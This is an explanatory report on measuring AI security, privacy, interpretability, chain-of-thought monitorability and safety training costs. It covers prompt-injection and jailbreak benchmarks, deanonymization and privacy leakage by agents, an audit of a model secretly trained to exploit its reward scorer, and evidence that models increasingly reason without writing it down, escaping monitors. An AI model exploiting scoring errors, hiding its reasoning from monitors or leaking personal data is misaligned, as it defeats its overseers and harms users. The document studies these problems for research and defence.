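Whether the defence is worth a seven-point drop in task completion depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose one task in 100 contains an injection, and a quarter of injections hijack the unprotected agent. That agent would be hijacked once in 400 tasks, while the defence would leave 28 more of those tasks unfinished. The defence is clearly worth using for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it may not be for one that only sorts newsletters.

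Current agents score much higher, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material and 99.99% of direct ones. If attacks were independent, an agent that resisted 97.13% of them would have about an even chance of falling for at least one of 24. The score doesn't measure how much useful work the agent completes.

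A near-perfect score can also mean that the attacks have become too easy to resist. *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an AI attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses before release. According to the accompanying paper, the attacker beat human red teamers on a set of prompt-injection challenges, and its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The security company PromptArmor describes its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks, but one verified success is enough to show that the model wasn't immune, even if no attacks succeeded on other benchmarks.

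### Whether security follows investment or capability

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a developer puts into them. It compared models' scores on GPQA, the science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. In a linear fit, the GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

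A weak link with capability doesn't by itself show that investment is the cause. Differences within a single model are better evidence, because they hold general capability fixed. The institute found the same model much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other requests. FAR.AI found a similar difference between versions. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks in the expert set fell from ten to none, while the other four domains stayed as exposed or got worse. Work aimed at biology would produce that pattern, but a general gain in capability would not obviously do so. Biology may also be easier to defend, since fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones.

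Some evidence does suggest that larger or more capable models are more secure. TELUS Digital, which sells AI services, found that models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time, far more often than large ones. In August 2026, F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability. These findings are compatible with the institute's low R² if size makes large models much more secure than very small ones but makes little difference among the leading models. Large models also tend to come from companies that can afford more security work, so TELUS Digital's comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that work.

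F5 placed Grok 4.5 last among that month's new models. In a later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third. The rapid rise suggests that weak security is not a fixed feature of xAI's models, though the newer model may differ in capability as well as safeguards.

These sources inferred investment from what developers had built, such as the layered input and output filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had refined for more than a year before FAR.AI's test. None measured it directly. Effort is the most plausible explanation for the large differences among leading models, but a firm estimate would need data on staff, spending or computing power. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a leading model's capability is a poor guide to its security.

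A successful attack can do more damage when the model is more capable. The institute's universal jailbreaks extracted information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

### Theft of the model

All of these measures assume the attacker reaches the model through its developer's service. Someone who steals the model's parameters, or weights, can run it elsewhere, switch off the filters and cheaply train away its refusals. The developer can't repair the stolen copy. The institute found the same problems with models whose weights are public.

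A model could come first in every jailbreak test even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server. Resistance to theft therefore needs a separate measure, based on the company's servers, staff and access controls rather than the model's answers. Public model rankings rarely include one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), which introduced a safety index, lists model theft among the risks the index does not yet score.

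## Measuring privacy protection

Models memorise some of the text they are trained on, so someone who steals a model's weights may also get personal information. AI systems can violate privacy in other ways too. Suppose a woman once described her illness on a web forum under a pseudonym. A model trained on the forum might repeat her post to a stranger. A model that was not trained on the post might still work out who wrote it after reading it. If she mentions the illness to an AI assistant while planning a holiday, the assistant might include it in an email to her employer. These failures need separate tests, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

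### Extracting memorised text

In the standard extraction test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences.

A test for memorisation has to use long continuations, because a capable model can guess short ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its public training data and 5,000 newer ones. When the continuation was ten tokens long, the model reproduced it for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures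 were 0.74% and 0.04%.

A model may have memorised a text even when attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in a newer book by the same author. They count this as memorisation, but the model was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

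Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but they work unevenly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in 2025. They recovered nearly the whole text of a few books from one model after bypassing its safeguards, and two others supplied long passages without any bypass. Most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less. The safeguards had evidently hidden some memorised text without removing it. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, though, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat one private person's details.

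### Detecting whether a record was used

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients' records, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Most membership inference attacks work because models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Researchers often summarise an attack's success by its AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random unused one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that strong attacks worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but with an AUC below 0.7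 in practical settings.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B. The developer's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the control.

Even with this comparison, which no real attacker would have, the evidence about single documents was weak. The main attack had an AUC of 0.767. With false alarms on 1% of unused documents, it identified only 3.8% of the documents used once in training. If one in 100 suspected documents had been in the training data, about 96% of the alarms would be false.

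However, evidence accumulates quickly across a collection of documents. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. The attack also works better when the model has seen a document repeatedly. It began to catch most scientific papers somewhere between four and eight exposures.

In the experiment, papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar ones. This increase was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. Anyone who only compared the two models could have wrongly concluded that the unused papers were in the training data.

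### Working out who someone is

A model can infer personal facts from text it is given, whether or not that text was in its training data. To test this, researchers need people whose identities they already know. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) found 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the identifying details and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so truly pseudonymous users are probably harder to identify.

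Capability and privacy conflict directly here. In a larger matching test, Lermen and colleagues first searched for similar profiles and then had a language model reason about the best candidates. Adding the reasoning step raised the share of users matched from 4.4% to 45.1%, with 99% of guesses correct either way. The same skill is useful to a historian or a fraud investigator, so a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at legitimate work.

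Removing names gives limited protection. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people. After they masked named entities in a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced identification accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search, which a test of only the final answer would miss.

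### Sending information to the wrong person

An agent can complete its task and still disclose too much. Tests of appropriate disclosure usually use contextual integrity, the idea that privacy depends on whether information is passed on in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. For example, it may be appropriate to mention a medical appointment in a message to a person's spouse but not in one to their manager.

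*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) measures privacy protection with 117 scenarios. Each has a simulated set of apps, a request, a recipient, and lists of what the agent must and must not share. Across 15 agents, the average leakage rate was 67.9%. The researchers searched for scenarios in which other agents leaked, so the rates are better for ranking agents than for estimating how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

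The ranking shows that a capable agent may still leak private information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Refusals can make an agent look better at protecting privacy than it is. One agent leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Three simple interventions reduced the leak rate on attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more likely to include what they should.

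Long-term memory creates more opportunities for personal details to leak. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with two invented users who had unusual personal details, so any later mention of those details probably came from memory. The memories shown to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced leakage, but all five assistants still revealed something afterwards. In a demonstration with email access, Gemini also passed stored details to an outside recipient.

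Training for helpfulness can make this worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model include remembered details where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Training data is the one area of the three where developers can offer a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M a training procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

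Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at zero the record makes no difference. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. A procedure that simply published each record with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so developers make δ tiny, typically around one divided by the number of records.

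Suppose ε is 2, δ is practically zero, and an observer starts at even odds that a developer used a certain record. Whatever model comes out, it can be at most e², or 7.39, times as likely with the record as without it. The observer's odds can therefore rise from 1 to 1 to at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of

7.39 / (1 + 7.39) = 88%

An observer who started out 1% sure could become only about 7% sure. This limit weakens quickly as ε rises. An observer who started out 50% sure could become up to 98% sure when ε is 4 and 99.995% sure when ε is 10.

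The same inequality limits membership inference. When ε is 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of unused records can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of used ones. Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source of documents, and their strongest attack correctly flagged 31.4%. Differential privacy with an ε of 2 would have ruled out that result if each document had counted as one record.

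This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds if someone steals the weights, because, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, further computation that doesn't use the private data can't weaken it. But a model can still learn general patterns and apply them to someone, so the guarantee doesn't protect against the inferences in the previous tests. Nor does it stop an agent from revealing information it should keep private.

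### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to fit that record better. Ordinary training needs only the batch's combined gradient, so this step adds computing work.
3. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no record can have more than a limited influence.
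4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise from a bell curve to the value for every parameter.
5. Update the model with the noisy average, and start again with a new batch.

Every update reveals a little about the data. Software called a privacy accountant uses the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of records and the number of updates to calculate the total privacy loss. Developers can also choose ε first and use the accountant to calculate how much noise they need.

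Clipping reduces accuracy because it weakens the records with the most to teach the model, and noise blurs what remains. The main remedy is an enormous batch. If a batch has B records, the model has m parameters, and σ is the noise setting, the total length of the noise in the average is about

σ × C × √m / B

For a model with a billion parameters, σ at 0.61 and C at 1, the noise is about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient when each batch has 1,000 records, but only about 4% as long when each batch has 518,000. Noise partly cancels out over many updates, so its length in a single update doesn't fully determine its effect on training. Still, the calculation shows why private training needs so much data and computing power.

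Developers who use differential privacy also have to find new training settings. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) showed that a standard way of carrying settings over from small models to large ones fails under differential privacy, and proposed replacements.

### Scaling laws for private models

Scaling laws predict how a model's error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives such laws for private models, using models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters trained at 18 noise levels. If training used 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one.

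More computing power eventually stops improving the model. With data from 100 million people and ε set to 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10^20 operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. To improve it further, a developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee.

These results help explain how larger models can both memorise more and cope with noise. Without privacy protection, a larger model has more room to store individual passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the amount of extractable text increases with both model capacity and repetition. With DP-SGD, quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the total length of the noise, but doubling the batch size cancels the increase. A larger model can therefore use its extra capacity if the developer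 also has enough data and computing power. Larger batches use each record more often, so adding computing power without more data brings diminishing returns.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, about 10^23 operations and an ε of about 10. By the calculation above, an ε of 10 gives almost no formal guarantee against someone inferring whether a person's data was used in training. It may still be useful in practice, since they note that training with ε values even above 1,000 has defended against attempts to reconstruct training records.

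### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), calls it the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Training ran for 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. In total, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, while the standard recommendation for ordinary models is 20 per parameter.

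The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10, but it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mix could contain up to seven copies of a document, each counted separately. If someone's secret appears in two sequences, ε for that secret doubles to 4 and the 88% ceiling rises to 98%. If it appears in seven, the ceiling exceeds 99.9999%.

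VaultGemma scored well below a non-private model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

VaultGemma's scores are closer to those of GPT-2, from 2019, than to those of Gemma 3. Privacy protection may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

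The trivia score points to a conflict between privacy and factuality. Differential privacy is meant to keep a model from absorbing a fact that appears in only one record. Ideally, the model would then say it doesn't know. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private models tended to invent something instead. When models wrote articles on scientific topics, an automated checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. In a small experiment with fictional facts, an ordinary GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. A GPT-2 trained privately with ε at 30 needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε at 13 or below it learned none. The researchers didn't try training private models to abstain. Such training might reduce the inventions without restoring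 the missing knowledge.

No larger open model with private pretraining appears to have followed. The team's 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues), covers private fine-tuning, which protects only the data added at that stage.

### Cheaper protection

Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data, and filtering removes items such as phone numbers. Neither adds noise to training. Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that deduplication can help a great deal, since their attack detected most papers that the model had been trained on eight times but few documents that it had been trained on once. But deduplication can miss a paraphrase, and training on a single copy can still leave a trace in the model. A filter removes only what its designers specified, and the masked interviews in *AgentDoxx* show how much identifying detail can remain.

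Google tested its Gemma models for memorisation on about a million samples of training text. Every non-private model had memorised some of the text, but newer ones had memorised less, which Google attributes to changes in their design and training. The test found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but it covered only the samples and prompts that the testers tried, whereas the formal guarantee covers every sequence.

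Some developers may not need a guarantee that strong. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, whereas users of most commercial models see only the output. This argument is weaker if the weights are public or could be stolen. A developer that trains on public web pages may reasonably settle for deduplication and filtering. One that trains on hospital notes has more reason to accept less accurate answers, and possibly some loss of fairness or explainability, in return for a guarantee. The protected unit should then be the patient, because one patient's notes can fill many sequences.

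## Measuring interpretability

Interpretability is how well people can find out why a model behaves as it does, for example why a hospital's model, trained on patients' notes, flagged one patient and not another. The practical way to measure it is to test whether someone who has studied the model can predict its behaviour on new inputs, explain an answer it has already given, or correct a fault. The evidence can come from the model's internals, meaning its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), or from the reasoning it writes out before answering.

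### Testing an explanation

An explanation of a model's decision can sound plausible and still be wrong. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a tool gives the applicant's low income as the reason. This is plausible because banks often reject people for low income, but the model may have relied on the applicant's postcode. To check, the bank can rerun the model with higher incomes and leave the rest of the application unchanged. If the model still rejects the application however high the income, the rejection did not depend on low income.

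Researchers test an explanation of a network's behaviour by switching off the part that supposedly produces it, or holding that part at its average value. The part is necessary if the behaviour then disappears, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they switch off everything else. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article about a tool for reading concepts from activations, also calls for evidence that a model uses the same representation in different contexts.

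A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Even if a vector makes a model more polite, it may not stand for politeness. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered for four tasks, each at a different strength. Testing it at only one strength would have missed the other three tasks.

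Many researchers interpret a model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a few active "features" from a very long list. These features often look meaningful, but so can features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The usual summary scores are often not enough to distinguish the two cases, so untrained networks are a useful control.

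A more demanding test is to plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the team that could only converse with the model did not. Searching the training data helped, so the result does not show how much looking inside the model contributed.

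In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron (a small computing unit in the network) in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find planted behaviours, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. Tests like these have a known right answer to check findings against, which most explanations lack. Their main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, especially when the auditors know there is something to look for.

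### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous offences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the long-held assumption that a readable model, such as a short list of rules, will be less accurate than an opaque one, such as a neural network. Her claim is mainly about structured data.

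One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors. A model that fits into one sentence was about as accurate on data from Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A defendant's lawyer can check this rule by hand and object to its use of age and sex.

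Rudin suggests that noise is part of the reason. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many factors that the data don't include, so many models reach roughly the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple.

Rudin also objects to keeping the complex model and explaining it afterwards. If a simple explanation matched the complex model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person relying on it may not know which ones.

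For loans, bail and similar decisions, this is a strong argument for making vendors show that their opaque model beats a good simple one. The argument is much weaker for text and images, where a single word or pixel means little by itself. Nobody has a readable list of rules that can write software, so we have to measure how much performance language models lose when they are made interpretable.

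### A frontier between capability and circuit size

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured the interpretability of small models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The transformer is the network design behind most language models. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, nearly all the weights are in use, so each neuron is connected to many others. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

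The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of the model's parts that could still do the task to a fixed standard while every other part stayed at its average value. The interpretability score is the average number of connections per circuit, and a lower score is better. The researchers measured capability by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token.

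At equal pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models'. The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

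The best evidence comes from a task in which the model must close a list in code with either one bracket or two. The researchers worked out that the model estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. In a longer list, the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, a failure nobody had looked for. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability, which the researchers had not analyzed.

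Gao and colleagues found that zeroing more weights in a model of fixed size shrinks its circuits but raises the loss, which moves the model along the trade-off frontier between capability and interpretability. Making the model bigger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, so the frontier moves outward. In the bigger model, the nonzero weights can be placed among more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero connections.

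But the chart leaves out computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power would give up a great deal of capability for this kind of interpretability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capability of the best systems, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A researcher also needed about a day to understand one circuit, on tasks far simpler than anything a customer would pay for.

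A use of sparse models that takes less compute might be to explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and both tasks were tiny.

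### Single neurons in ordinary models

Researchers turned to sparse models and autoencoders because the neurons of ordinary networks seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several papers in 2026 argue that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, without training a second network.

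In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the open model Qwen3-32B as separate halves. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

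Some of that rise comes from better tools, and some from a broader idea of what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call the inputs unrelated. Cammarata presents the 90% only as a rough estimate from preliminary audits.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), companion work at Goodfire, put neuron descriptions through harder tests. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. From a description alone, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though a vague description might be enough for that. In a stricter test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong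 activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, so the descriptions capture most of what a neuron does when it is strongly active.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both for questions about the author of a Gospel and for questions about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper. This effect on the output explains why the neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated topics.

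Even if a person can interpret each neuron in a model, the model may use too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token (37.9% of its total), and the largest needed about 286,000 (21.5%). At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the explanation of a single token from the largest model.

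The neuron findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured the size of circuits, not the clarity of their parts. A dense model can have clear neurons and still combine too many of them for anyone to follow. Its individual weights are also hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

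Partial explanations of models have probably become less expensive. If the neurons of ordinary models are mostly interpretable, people can study a working product without retraining it at hundreds of times the cost. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that using neurons to steer a model's behaviour works about as well as trained methods. They also checked models that developers had trained to do badly on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which could not be determined from the WMDP scores alone.

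### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models offer evidence that is easier to get, since anyone can read the steps they write out. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that this kind of monitoring might not remain possible.

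OpenAI's basic method of measurement comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and has to detect something that the researchers can check independently. In one kind of test they add a hint to a question, establish whether the hint changed the answer, and ask whether the monitor could tell. In another they ask the monitor whether the model's work has some property, such as code that cheats its tests. The score is

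share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the other cases scores 0.72. One that always raises the alarm catches every real case but scores zero, and one that raises it at random scores at most 0.25. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a weak monitor can make a model look harder to interpret than it is.

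Guan and colleagues found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. A developer can use this finding by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two may be about equally capable, but the smaller one produces more reasoning for a monitor to read. The computing power needed per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model a fifth as large that writes ten times as many tokens would need about twice as much computing power. Guan and colleagues call this extra computing power a monitorability tax. The customer would also wait longer. On the hardest tasks, there may be no smaller model that can match the large one, however long it reasons.

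### Whether capability helps

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. If the model can solve the problem before writing anything, what it writes may leave out the steps that mattered. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the central aim of pretraining, so the same progress that makes models more capable also lets them do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the network's design had a similar effect.

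The study's second measure was how well a model can control what its written reasoning looks like when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little of this ability. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. OpenAI rightly calls both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason without writing out its steps may still write them out. But it interprets the two together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

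Recent releases fit that forecast. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

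Training may recover some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, by methods such as compressing it. The extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without such damage. Because the damage was deliberate, it is still unknown whether the method can offset the effects of steady gains in pretraining.

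Progress in capability does help researchers understand models' internals. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons, which no human team could do for hundreds of thousands of them. Better design can also make a network easier to interpret. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, but found that 99% to 100% were interpretable after adopting later design changes that engineers had made to help deep networks learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, so the gain in interpretability was a side effect of changes intended to improve learning.

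For now, the harm probably matters more than the help, because developers already use written reasoning to oversee agents at work, while the neuron studies were research on open models. Lindsey expects written reasoning to reveal less as models improve, which makes it more urgent to develop and use monitors that read a model's activations directly. If those monitors become as effective as reading the reasoning, more capable models could be easier to understand overall, even if they write less down.

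Outsiders could track at least one aspect of interpretability if developers published the relevant figures. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks every leading company to report how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has already done.

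## Measuring what safety training costs in capability

Private training and weight-sparse networks reduce capability by design. It is less obvious why training a model to refuse dangerous requests would make it worse at mathematics. Comparing otherwise matched versions of a model, with and without that training, can show whether it does.

### The basic experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting model and keep it fixed.
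2. Train versions of it that differ only in the safety step.
3. Run the same tests of capability, safety and over-refusal on the starting model and on every version, with the same instructions and the same limit on answer length.
4. Vary the strength of the safety step, for example by using more safety examples or giving them more weight in training.
5. Plot capability against safety and draw the trade-off frontier through the best combinations.

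The alignment tax of a version is

capability score before the safety step − capability score after it

A model whose capability score drops from 80% to 77% after safety training has a safety tax of three points. If the score rises to 82%, the tax is minus two points, which some researchers call an alignment bonus. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes what the experiment should test.

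A measured capability loss means little without the safety gain that came with it, since training that changes nothing in the model causes no loss. It also helps to train another version of the model for just as long on ordinary, harmless conversations. Any further training can make a model lose some abilities, and this version shows how much of the loss would have happened without the safety training.

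### Costs that the score misses

The tax leaves out the computing power that safety training uses, though this is often small. OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model, by training GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final training runs for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

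Delay can cause a larger loss of capability. Suppose safety work delays every new model by a month. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the developer will always be selling a model whose horizon is about 18% shorter than it could have been.

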